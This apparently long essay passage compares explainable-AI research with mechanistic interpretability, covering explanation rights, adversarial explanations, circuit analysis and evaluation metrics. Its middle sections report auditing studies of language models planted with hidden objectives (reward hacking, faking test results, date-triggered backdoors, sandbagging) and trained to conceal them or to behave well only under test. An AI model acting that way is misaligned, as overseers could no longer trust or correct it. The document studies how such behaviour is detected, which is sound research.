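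Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a bank could argue that its credit model isn't legally high-risk and that Article 86 therefore doesn't cover it. The Omnibus also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. An applicant refused a loan today therefore has a stronger claim under the GDPR. Even later, Article 86 will apply only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

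BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, reads Article 86 ambitiously, arguing that an explanation should enable people to recognise a breach of the law and complain to an authority, for instance because the system used biased data or wasn't properly validated. An explanation of a single refusal would rarely reveal either problem. Somebody would have to examine the model across many cases. The Omnibus could help by letting the EU's AI Office order operators of the systems it supervises to provide access and explanations. So compliance can also require knowledge of the model as a whole, and a legal purpose doesn't always lead to explanations that laypeople can read.

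### When the explainer has something to hide

A counterfactual explanation can be true and still mislead. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 0.30, and an applicant gets 0.36. Suppose also that the estimate would fall by 0.02 for every 1,000 less in debt, by 0.01 for every 1,000 more in income, and by 0.06 if the applicant lived in another district. The bank would then have approved the loan if the applicant had owed 3,000 less, earned 6,000 more, or lived in another district. A bank that wants to avoid a discrimination complaint can tell the applicant about the debt and leave out the district.

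The machine-learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings for explanations. An engineer debugging the bank's model is in a cooperative setting, because the producer and the reader of the explanation both want to find the fault. The bank and the refused applicant are in an adversarial one, because their interests conflict. Von Luxburg and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations computed after the fact are unsuitable for adversarial settings, because many different explanations fit the same decision and the party with something to hide can choose among them. Wachter and colleagues had hoped that counterfactuals would reconcile the opposing interests of companies and the people they make decisions about, but the bank in the example could comply with their proposal and still hide the role of the district.

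Much of user-facing XAI deals with an adversarial relationship between a company and a customer, although XAI is usually seen as the friendly side of the field and safety as the suspicious one. In safety work, the developer and the auditor usually want the same result, and the possible adversary is the model. A court can order a bank to disclose its records and fine it for lying, but a developer cannot make a language model answer reliably by threatening it with a penalty.

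### What a clean test record leaves open

If a harmless chatbot and one with a hidden objective give identical answers to every prompt in a developer's test set, any check that depends only on those answers must pass both or fail both. A larger test set makes it harder for the second chatbot to keep matching the first, but no developer can try every possible prompt.

Statistics help with failures that occur at random. If 10,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 3 in 10,000. For a chatbot that answers 10 million prompts a day, this allows for up to 3,000 failures daily. The estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send. For the 2023/2024 backdoor, even a billion test prompts dated 2023 would not show how the model behaves when the date is 2024. The problem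 is worse if a model can recognise signs that it is being tested, because a model with a hidden objective might then behave well only for the test.

A plausible explanation of one decision also doesn't help much in finding a hidden objective. As with the saliency scores for secure code, a correct explanation of a harmless answer could be equally correct for a model without a backdoor. Asking the model directly adds little if it learned during training to deny the objective.

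The argument supports looking for evidence beyond ordinary outputs, but a model's internals may not provide it, because two models with different objectives could also look alike on every internal feature that an auditor inspects. Researchers have begun to use auditing games to test whether internal evidence makes hidden objectives easier to find in practice.

### Auditing games with planted objectives

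In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues planted reward hacking, meaning that the model pursued high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring that guides training instead of doing what the scoring was supposed to reward. They also made the model conceal this objective through adversarial training, which taught it to resist prompts designed to expose it. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

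Two of the techniques from this game need no access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In the other, the auditor removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. Both might get around concealment that the model learned only in its role as an assistant. In a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), however, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

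Four teams and one planted objective are too few to compare tools, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. AuditBench, from February 2026, therefore uses an automated investigator and a much larger set of models. Its researchers chose 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, either with 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it, or with 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations that had revealed it.

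Many of the resulting models readily admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder training used conversations in which a model had admitted the behaviour, with the admission edited out. The stronger training also used the original admissions as examples of what not to write. The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways and combined each way with both strengths of concealment training, which produced the 56 models.

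The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it also had one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. This criterion is fairly lenient, since a real auditor would still have to find out which guess was correct. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, a second model wrote varied openings for the target model to continue as raw text, and the success rate rose to 58.0%.

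The white-box tools, which read or alter activations, included sparse autoencoders and "activation oracles", language models that describe another model's activations in words. How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Planting method | Concealment training | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better |
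| Demonstrations | Milder | About the same |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

In AuditBench, white-box tools helped only with the easiest group of models. In the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. If the main reason for examining internals is that a model may conceal something, white-box tools ought to be most valuable where concealment is strongest.

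The individual cases are more encouraging. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Using chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked follow-up questions, and identified the behaviour in 8 runs. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, and two black-box tools raised it to 15. In another case, where the model faked test results, the autoencoder produced useful evidence that the investigator did not use. It showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were directly relevant to the behaviour, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

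The second case suggests that a more capable investigator would get more out of the same tools, and Haiku 4.5 was not especially strong even when the benchmark appeared. There is also reason to expect worse results on real problems than on AuditBench, because the benchmark's behaviours come from narrow additional training, which tends to leave a small, readable trace in the activations. An objective that arose during ordinary training might be more diffuse.

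Black-box tools have performed better so far, but this does little to weaken the goals explanation, because researchers can be wrong about which method will serve their purpose. The results do, however, make it harder to argue that the search for hidden objectives *requires* mechanistic interpretability. A research programme with the same goal could have concentrated on clever prompting.

### XAI's debugging wing

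The more serious objection is that XAI researchers were looking for hidden flaws long before 2025. In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) divide XAI into a value-oriented culture, BLUE, and a validation-oriented culture, RED, named after the defending and attacking teams in computer security.

| | Value-oriented (BLUE) XAI | Validation-oriented (RED) XAI |
|---|---|---|
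| Purpose | Responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics | Research on data, exploring and debugging models |
| Main readers | Lay users, customers and patients | Model developers and AI researchers |
| When they use explanations | Mostly once the model is in use | Mostly during training |
| A good explanation is | Simple and easy to understand | Faithful to the model and data, and actionable |

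DARPA's end users and the people protected by the GDPR and Article 86 belong mainly in the first column. Biecek and Samek want more work in the second. They complain that reviewers often expect a user study for every new method, which makes it hard to publish techniques meant only for advanced developers. They base their claim that the BLUE culture dominates on a selection of highly cited review articles, mostly from 2023, which shows what survey writers emphasise but not how many researchers work on each side. They treat the two cultures as simplified types and mention SHAP as a method that serves both.

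The debugging work is older than their terms for it. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people around it. Machine-learning researchers use the name for models that get the right answer from an irrelevant cue. In 2019 Lapuschkin, Samek and colleagues used heatmaps to show that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in many of the horse pictures. The tag was also in the test set, so the classifier scored well. Anders, Samek and colleagues later published methods for finding and removing such cues, and in 2022 Pahde and colleagues used concept activation vectors for the same kind of debugging.

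Biecek and Samek also count the original 2016 LIME paper as RED, and it includes an experiment resembling a small auditing game. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them. They then tested whether people would notice the problem when shown explanations that highlighted the snow.

XAI research on debugging undermines a simple version of the goals explanation. Researchers in this area wanted to find faults that developers didn't know about and that ordinary test scores concealed. They wrote for technical readers and cared more about faithfulness to the model than about simplicity. Biecek and Samek recommend an "explorer mindset" for finding problems nobody has thought to look for. Their examples of what the RED culture might do include mechanistic work on small networks and on how language models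 store facts. If goals decided who worked with whom, these researchers and the mechanistic community should have ended up in the same field.

### Shortcuts and concealed objectives

Defenders of the goals explanation can reply that relying on a copyright tag is a different kind of fault from having a concealed objective. The horse classifier relied on the tag in ordinary pictures, including the ones it classified correctly, so anyone who looked at a heatmap for one of these pictures could have spotted the problem. Explaining the secure code that the backdoored model writes for 2023 would not reveal the backdoor.

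A hidden objective can also be harder to train away. If a developer removes the tags from the horse pictures, or adds them to pictures of other animals, the tags no longer predict the label, and further training will tend to weaken the classifier's dependence on them. Training against a concealed objective may only improve the concealment, since a model that has dropped the objective can earn the same score as one that has stopped revealing it. AuditBench deliberately trained models to conceal their behaviours. After this training, the models disclosed the behaviours far less often but still showed them more strongly than the original model did. An auditor also has to consider that a capable language model might behave differently during an evaluation, which was not a concern with the horse classifier.

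These are real reasons to want methods that don't depend on first seeing a suspicious output, but it is less clear how sharply they separate the two fields. Several of AuditBench's behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary answers, and the investigator finds them reliably through chat alone. Writing expected test results into code is a shortcut much like relying on the copyright tag. An image classifier can also have a backdoor that stays inactive until a particular pattern appears in the picture. Many cases fall between the copyright tag and the deceptive chatbot, and researchers from either tradition could have worked on them.

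The order of events also counts against this reply. The experiments that showed models hiding planted behaviours date from 2024 and 2025, when the two programmes had already been separate for years. Fear of future models could have separated them earlier, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that arguments about existential risk drew many newcomers into mechanistic interpretability. But in 2020 Olah and colleagues were studying image classifiers, which had shortcuts but no plausible hidden objectives, and they gave scientific curiosity as their reason.

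## Second explanation: research moved from image classifiers to language models

In 2020 Olah and colleagues were studying the internals of image classifiers, and much of the XAI field was explaining the same kind of model. By the end of 2021 members of the Circuits group were studying language models, for which pixel heatmaps and labelled concepts are much less useful. The second explanation is that this change caused the split, because the Circuits researchers had to replace their methods while XAI researchers still had plenty of classifiers to explain in banks and hospitals.

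### From one score to a long series of choices

InceptionV1 chooses from a fixed list of 1,000 classes. To explain why it answered "zebra", an analyst can take a single number, the zebra score, and work out how each pixel or concept affected it. A chatbot's answer has no obvious equivalent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens could take about $10^{470}$ different forms, and the model's probability for any one of them is a product of 100 separate predictions:

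$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{100} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token. This product measures wording more than content, which is a problem if an analyst uses it as the score to explain. "We cannot offer you this loan" and "Your application was unsuccessful" have different probabilities, although they report the same decision.

The analyst could instead explain each token separately. Every token depends on the whole prompt and on the answer so far, so a 500-token prompt and a 200-token answer give 200 × 500 + (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 119,900 attribution scores. The number alone isn't the difficulty. A heatmap for a picture 224 pixels square has 50,176 scores, and a layperson can see at once that they cluster on the zebra's stripes. For the chatbot, the reader gets 200 differently shaded copies of a document. (Picture heatmaps may be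 less clear than they look, since the crowd workers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues did little better than guessing.)

Ordinary saliency is often unhelpful even for explaining a single token. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Standard methods usually give the most weight to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word helps explain why GPT-2 predicted a verb ending in "-ing", but not why it predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

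Yin and Neubig therefore explained why the model chose one token instead of another. One of their methods erases each input word $x_i$ in turn. If $q$ is the model's score for a token and $x_{\neg i}$ is the prompt without that word, the contrastive saliency is

$$S^*(x_i) = \big[q(\text{barking} \mid x) - q(\text{barking} \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(\text{crying} \mid x) - q(\text{crying} \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

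The first bracket is the ordinary saliency score. With invented numbers, if the full prompt gives "barking" a score of 9 and "crying" a score of 5:

| Word erased | New score for "barking" | New score for "crying" | Ordinary saliency | Contrastive saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 3 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| dog | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The ordinary method ranks "from" first. The contrastive one ignores it, because it supports both verbs equally, and picks out "dog".

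To test this, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which a known word determines which form is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Ordinary saliency did not always beat random scores at finding that word, but contrastive saliency did in most cases. Contrastive saliency also helped people predict which of two words GPT-2 had chosen.

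The method still needs someone to choose the alternative token from tens of thousands. It also explains only one token, while a decision such as refusing a request may be spread over a paragraph. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) notes that many researchers had treated text generation as a classification of the first token. The paper appeared about a year after ChatGPT and found no earlier method for explaining a full generated text after the fact.

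### Uncatalogued concepts and self-explanation

Concept-based methods are also harder to apply to text because they rely on a catalogue of labelled concepts. Bau and colleagues could test every neuron against 1,197 concepts because people had already labelled lamps, stripes and skies in large image collections. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei reports that Anthropic, the company Amodei leads, found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial language model. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The examples suggest that no existing catalogue would be enough. One feature stood for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and another for genres of music that express discontent.

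Supplied concepts can still be useful. Fitting a single concept vector is arguably easier for text than for images, because a language model can write the labelled examples. But no existing list of concepts covers most of what a language model represents, which strengthened the case for learned features.

Unlike an image classifier, a chatbot can also explain itself. A refused loan applicant might find this the most natural kind of explanation, and could get it by asking one more question. However, the same model generates the explanation, which may not match the computation behind the decision. Amodei compares looking for deception by questioning a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is obviously unreliable.

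Some researchers are trying to improve these self-reports. Barez and colleagues list "introspective interpretability", in which models interpret themselves, as one of six current research orientations. Researchers at Anthropic have developed "introspection adapters" to get models to report behaviours they learned in training, and tested them on models including those in AuditBench. The possibility of self-explanation also connects the change of model to the goals explanation, since it makes little sense to worry that a classifier that only outputs scores will misdescribe its own aims.

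### A name chosen to distinguish circuits from saliency

The break with saliency came before the move to language, which weakens an explanation that otherwise seems good so far. By Olah and colleagues' account, Olah first tried to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. Interpretability in computer vision then mostly meant saliency maps, which many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, distrusted. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) recalls a long-standing colleague remarking matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was "bullshit".

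Olah described this conversation as the motive for the new term in posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote. He used "mechanistic interpretability" to tell sceptics that circuit analysis was quite different from saliency maps and deserved a second look. At OpenAI, the term referred to his goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms. It first appeared publicly in the 2020 Circuits thread.

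The term therefore marked a difference between two ways of explaining the same image classifiers, so the later move to language models can't have caused that difference. The researchers who used the term were not yet a separate community, though. Olah had presented the ideas behind the first Circuits essay in a 2019 keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization for explainable AI.

Images were the obvious choice for anyone who wanted the attention of machine-learning researchers. In *Against Monodomainism*, Saphra (2021) searched Google Scholar for papers from ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the papers found, 541 cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and 169 cited the Association for Computational Linguistics or "ACL", a ratio of 3.2 to 1. The ratio was higher for small standard datasets: 264 papers referred to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and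 only 16 to Wikitext or PTB, two text collections.

The true imbalance in citations may have been greater than 3.2 to 1, because the ACL search also included several sister conferences, while the CVPR search covered only CVPR. But researchers who never work with images may cite a CVPR paper for a network design first developed for vision, so the count is better evidence of where machine-learning researchers got their ideas than of what they worked on. Saphra complained that people who studied image classifiers could say they worked in "machine learning", while those who studied language had to name their subject.

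### The Circuits group turns to language

Amodei, Olah and others then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. By Amodei's account, they made mechanistic interpretability central to the company's direction and focused it on language models. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described the first results in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They wrote that the circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought" for language models, largely because transformers have parts that work differently from anything in InceptionV1.

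In a transformer language model, the residual stream is a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its output to this list. A researcher could rotate the list, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so no single position in the list is a natural place to look for a concept. Bau and colleagues had found many more concepts in the original neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier, than in a randomly rotated version, but a residual stream has no comparable original orientation.

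Another is the attention head, which moves information from one token's position to another's. In small transformers, Elhage and colleagues found "induction heads", which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Take a text that mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again, and assume that each word is one token:

1. A head in an earlier layer records, at the position of "Okafor", that the previous token was "Ms".
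2. At the second "Ms", the induction head matches the current token against these records, and the best match is at "Okafor".
3. The head copies "Okafor" into the prediction for the next token.

Elhage and colleagues point out that gradient-based saliency could misrepresent this process. An attention head divides its attention among positions in shares that add up to 1. If a position has share $a$, a small change in its matching score changes the share at a rate of $a(1-a)$. At a share of 0.5 the rate is 0.25, but at 0.999 it is about 0.001. When nearly all of the head's attention is on "Okafor", the gradient that leads back to the first "Ms" nearly vanishes, even though the head relied on that word to find the name. A saliency map could then highlight the name without showing why the head attended to it.

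The new work began with very small models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with no more than two layers, whereas GPT-3 had 96. They also left out the blocks of ordinary neurons, which hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because they had made much less progress in understanding those blocks. Olah said in 2023 that superposition is a good deal more common in transformers than in vision models. According to Amodei, it held up progress until researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. The move to language models thus gave researchers a strong reason to adopt sparse autoencoders, one of their most characteristic tools, although the Circuits group had already found superposition in InceptionV1.

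The 2021 paper also gives a safety motive that was absent from the 2020 essay. Elhage and colleagues begin with the unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour of large language models, and hope that reverse engineering might help researchers anticipate safety problems in future models. This supports a stronger version of the explanation, in which the new models changed the researchers' goals as well as their methods. GPT-3 certainly gave people more to worry about than image classifiers did. But members of the group changed their employer, models and stated purpose within about two years, and the order of events doesn't show which change led to the others. They may have chosen language models because they were already worried about where AI was heading.

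### NLP researchers were already there

The Circuits researchers remained largely separate from NLP researchers after turning to language models in 2021, so the type of model did not determine who worked with whom. NLP researchers had already been examining the internals of language models for years. In 2015, for instance, Karpathy and colleagues found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths in networks trained on text. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic interpretability was new within computer vision, but that in language its goals and methods directly continued an existing field.

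Elhage and colleagues knew of earlier work on language models. They credit several studies that had matched attention heads with grammatical structures, but say their own work differs most in its goal, which was to explain the mechanism end to end rather than describe attention patterns empirically. As a secondary difference, they mention that they studied transformers that predict the next token rather than ones like BERT, which fills in missing words. This difference in models can't explain much, since Karpathy and colleagues had also studied networks that predict text one step at a time.

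Researchers don't usually define the field by model type either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it produces, which must be causal and falsifiable, among other conditions. Their definition covers neural networks in general, so an analysis of an image classifier would qualify.

### Attribution and image research continue

Researchers adapted older XAI methods as language models took over, although this explanation also predicts that those methods should have faded. NLP researchers were borrowing saliency methods from computer vision by 2016. In March 2021, nine months before Elhage and colleagues published their framework, *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2021) explained why text classifiers had chosen one label over another. Its approach included intervening on the classifiers' internal representations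 as well as highlighting words.

Yin and Neubig extended contrastive explanations to next-token prediction in 2022, and TextGenSHAP applied SHAP-style attribution to generated text in 2023. These tools are more awkward than a heatmap over a picture, but NLP researchers value them. In a survey for *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a study of how interpretability has influenced NLP, attribution accounted for 17.2% of the papers that respondents suggested as important, the same share as mechanistic interpretability.

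Mechanistic researchers have even returned to using gradients. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation. They conclude that the community has given up its early aim of distinguishing itself from saliency. The return to gradients would be hard to explain if language models had forced the two programmes to use incompatible methods.

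Research on explaining image models has also continued. Vision was still the most common application in explainability papers at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, at 46% compared with 26% for language (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, 2026). *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) classifies methods from a human-centred perspective, much as earlier XAI surveys did, but also covers multimodal language models, which process images as well as text.

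That extension reflects a wider change. Khanbayov and Kurban found that language-related topics began to rise steeply at CVPR only in 2023, with papers on vision-language models reaching about 70 in 2025. The Circuits group had therefore moved to language well before most vision researchers became interested in it. In the meantime, the two sides often studied different models, which could have let their vocabulary and habits diverge.

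Since then, the two fields have increasingly had the same models to study, so if different models had kept them apart, the gap should have started to close. There are some signs of this in Barez and colleagues' account of how once separate lines of research on the internals of vision and language models have increasingly come together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". However, these researchers were already studying internals. In 2025, Dhar and colleagues still described mechanistic interpretability and traditional XAI as mostly parallel work.

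### If the Circuits group had stayed with images

If the group had kept studying image classifiers after 2021, its methods would probably be quite different. It would have had no induction heads to find, less superposition to untangle and less need for features that nobody had labelled. The move to language models is therefore a good explanation of the methods that mechanistic researchers developed, and of why those methods diverged so quickly from pixel heatmaps after 2021.

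The move to language models is much less convincing as an explanation of why the communities are separate. Olah had already chosen a name to set circuits apart from saliency, and would have had the same reason to keep using it if research had stayed on image classifiers. Even if all XAI researchers had switched to language models in the same year, many would still have been writing explanations for loan applicants and doctors. The group that did switch found others already studying the internals of language models, often with similar methods, and did not join them.

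## Third explanation: the two communities count different things as evidence

The third explanation for the split is that the two communities never agreed on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one, which may be why studying the same models did not bring them together. XAI researchers look for explanations that help people, while mechanistic researchers look for explanations they can confirm by intervening on a network. Work that meets one standard could easily look unproven to people who hold the other.

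### Tests with people

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, the lead author of the TCAV paper, sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, which Moshkovitz and colleagues still use as a reference point in their 2026 position paper:

- Application-grounded tests have experts do a real task. Loan officers might decide on real applications with and without explanations.
- Human-grounded tests have laypeople do a simplified task, such as guessing what the model will output.
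- Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. A program computes a score, for instance for how few inputs an explanation mentions.

The wolf and husky experiment in the 2016 LIME paper tested how explanations affect people's trust in a deliberately bad classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier got a wolf without snow and a husky with snow wrong. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and what they thought it relied on, then answered again after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

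This is a large effect for a small study, but there was no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow because they looked at the pictures twice. The experiment also measured trust in the classifier as a whole rather than reliance, which is whether people follow a model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. DARPA's plan to compare the same system with and without explanations was better suited to measuring reliance.

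An explanation can improve reliance without describing the model's computation. A note that the credit model is often wrong about self-employed applicants could help a loan officer decide when to overrule it. A mechanistic researcher would hardly call the note an explanation, because it doesn't describe how the model works. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

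### Deleting inputs and randomising weights

XAI researchers also test faithfulness, and many of their tests need no users. A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes as much as it should.

Take the loan applicant with an estimated default probability of 0.50, compared with an average of 0.20. The SHAP values were +0.22 for missed payments, +0.13 for debt and −0.05 for income. Suppose that replacing one of these inputs with its average value removes exactly its share:

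| Inputs replaced | Highest SHAP value first | Lowest SHAP value first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Two | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| All three | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The probability falls quickly in the first column, which supports the ranking. An explanation that ranked income first would have done badly, because replacing income raises the probability.

Deletion results are harder to interpret for pictures. If a program blacks out the zebra's stripes, the classifier may fail because it has never seen a zebra with a hole in it. Hooker and colleagues (2019) therefore retrained the classifier on altered pictures before measuring its performance. The tests measure slightly different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

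In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a more basic requirement: because a saliency map is supposed to explain a particular trained network, it should change when what the network has learned is destroyed. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until the whole network was random. At each stage they recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original.

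Maps made from plain gradients and from GradCAM changed when layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced essentially the same map however many layers were random. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had disappeared almost at once, a change that anyone judging by eye could have missed.

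Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training pictures, but such networks do no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. They compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, and its output looked much like some of the saliency maps.

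The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the failing methods had performed very well on other measures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the pictures, so the earlier failures were not conclusive. It used tasks in which each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its map for the trained network clearly differed from its map for a random one. The 2018 check is still useful for rejecting a method for a given task, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

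Kim and Gilmer worked on both the TCAV paper and the 2018 check. Researchers close to user-facing XAI were therefore demanding evidence about the network itself two years before the Circuits thread began.

### Patching, ablation and circuit scores

Activation patching tests whether one internal part of a model causes an output. Consider an induction head that copies "Okafor" after a second "Ms". A researcher can test it with two prompts that differ only in the name:

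1. Run the model on a clean prompt, where the earlier name is "Ms Okafor", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which is identical except that the earlier name is "Ms Lindgren".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at the second "Ms" replace the head's output with the one saved from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the prediction has moved back towards "Okafor".

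Let $F$ be the model's score for "Okafor" minus its score for "Lindgren". Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the effect of patching component $k$ as

$$\Delta_F(k) = F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Dividing this effect by $F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}$ gives the fraction of the behaviour the patch recovers. In a made-up example, $F$ is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching, so the effect is 6 and the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75.

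Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of importing one from another run. The researcher replaces its activation with a neutral value, such as zero or its average over many prompts. With ablation, a researcher can score a whole circuit $S$ in two ways, which Barez and colleagues define as

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{F(S \text{ ablated})}{F(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{F(\text{all but } S \text{ ablated})}{F(\text{full model})}$$

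Suppose the full model scores 4 on clean prompts, 0.8 without the circuit, and 3 with only the circuit working. Necessity is then 0.8 and sufficiency is 0.75. Circuit researchers often call the sufficiency score the circuit's faithfulness. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of random sets of the same number of components, and checking that ablating the circuit leaves unrelated behaviours alone.

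A circuit made up of the entire model would get a perfect sufficiency score but explain nothing. Lan and colleagues therefore describe a minimality condition, under which removing any single component from the circuit must make it match the model less well.

These scores are less objective than they look. If two heads do the same job, ablating either one alone changes little, so both seem unnecessary. Replacing "Okafor" with "Lindgren" tests how the model chooses between names, whereas deleting the name tests something broader, and the two tests could point to different components. Switching from raw scores to probabilities can also change which components rank highest. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper eventually showed that both were partly right, but their experimental methods had made the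 results incomparable.

### One explanation judged both ways

Suppose the bank's chatbot drafts letters to customers and sometimes uses the wrong surname. An engineer suggests this happens because, when the model reaches "Ms", it repeats the surname that followed the previous "Ms" in the customer's file.

In a user study, loan officers might predict which surname the model will write for each new file. If they are right 90% of the time with the explanation and 60% without it, the explanation passes. Barez and colleagues call this gain of 30 percentage points explanation utility. The explanation also passes a deletion test if removing "Ms Okafor" from the file cuts the probability of "Okafor" from 0.9 to 0.1.

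The engineer's explanation could still be wrong. Perhaps the model repeats the most recent surname, whatever title comes before it. Both explanations predict the same output for any file in which the last surname follows "Ms", so if most of the test files were like that, neither test would have distinguished between them. A mechanistic researcher could look for the model's internal record that "Okafor" followed "Ms" and overwrite it with the corresponding record from a file that says "Mr Okafor". If the model still copies the name, the engineer's explanation is false, even though it helped the loan officers.

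Testing the model on a file that mentions "Ms Okafor" and then "Mr Lindgren" would also distinguish between the two accounts, without examining the model's internals. Patching is more useful when nobody has thought of the right file to test.

Conversely, a list of attention heads with a recovery of 0.75 may be correct and yet leave the loan officers no better at catching wrong letters. It would still be a good result for an engineer who wants to repair the model. One project can use both kinds of test, as the Charles River Analytics team did in DARPA's programme.

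### What 617 papers claim to test

User studies are rare in explainability papers at machine-learning conferences, though they should be common if XAI researchers judged explanations mainly by their effect on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading conferences in the field. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, filter the matches and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. When the researchers checked 25 answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. The questions were about what papers claim to do, so the results don't show whether the tests were any good.

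They ran the same questions on papers from CVPR 2025, the computer vision conference, and ACL 2025, the computational linguistics one:

| Share of papers | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Define explainability formally | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Claim to test faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Include a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
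| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| Mainly concept-based, including sparse autoencoders | 31% | 42% | 25% |
| Mainly mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 8% | 27% |
| Mainly feature attribution | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Demonstrate uses in computer vision | 46% | 100% | 13% |
| Demonstrate uses in language | 26% | 0% | 77% |

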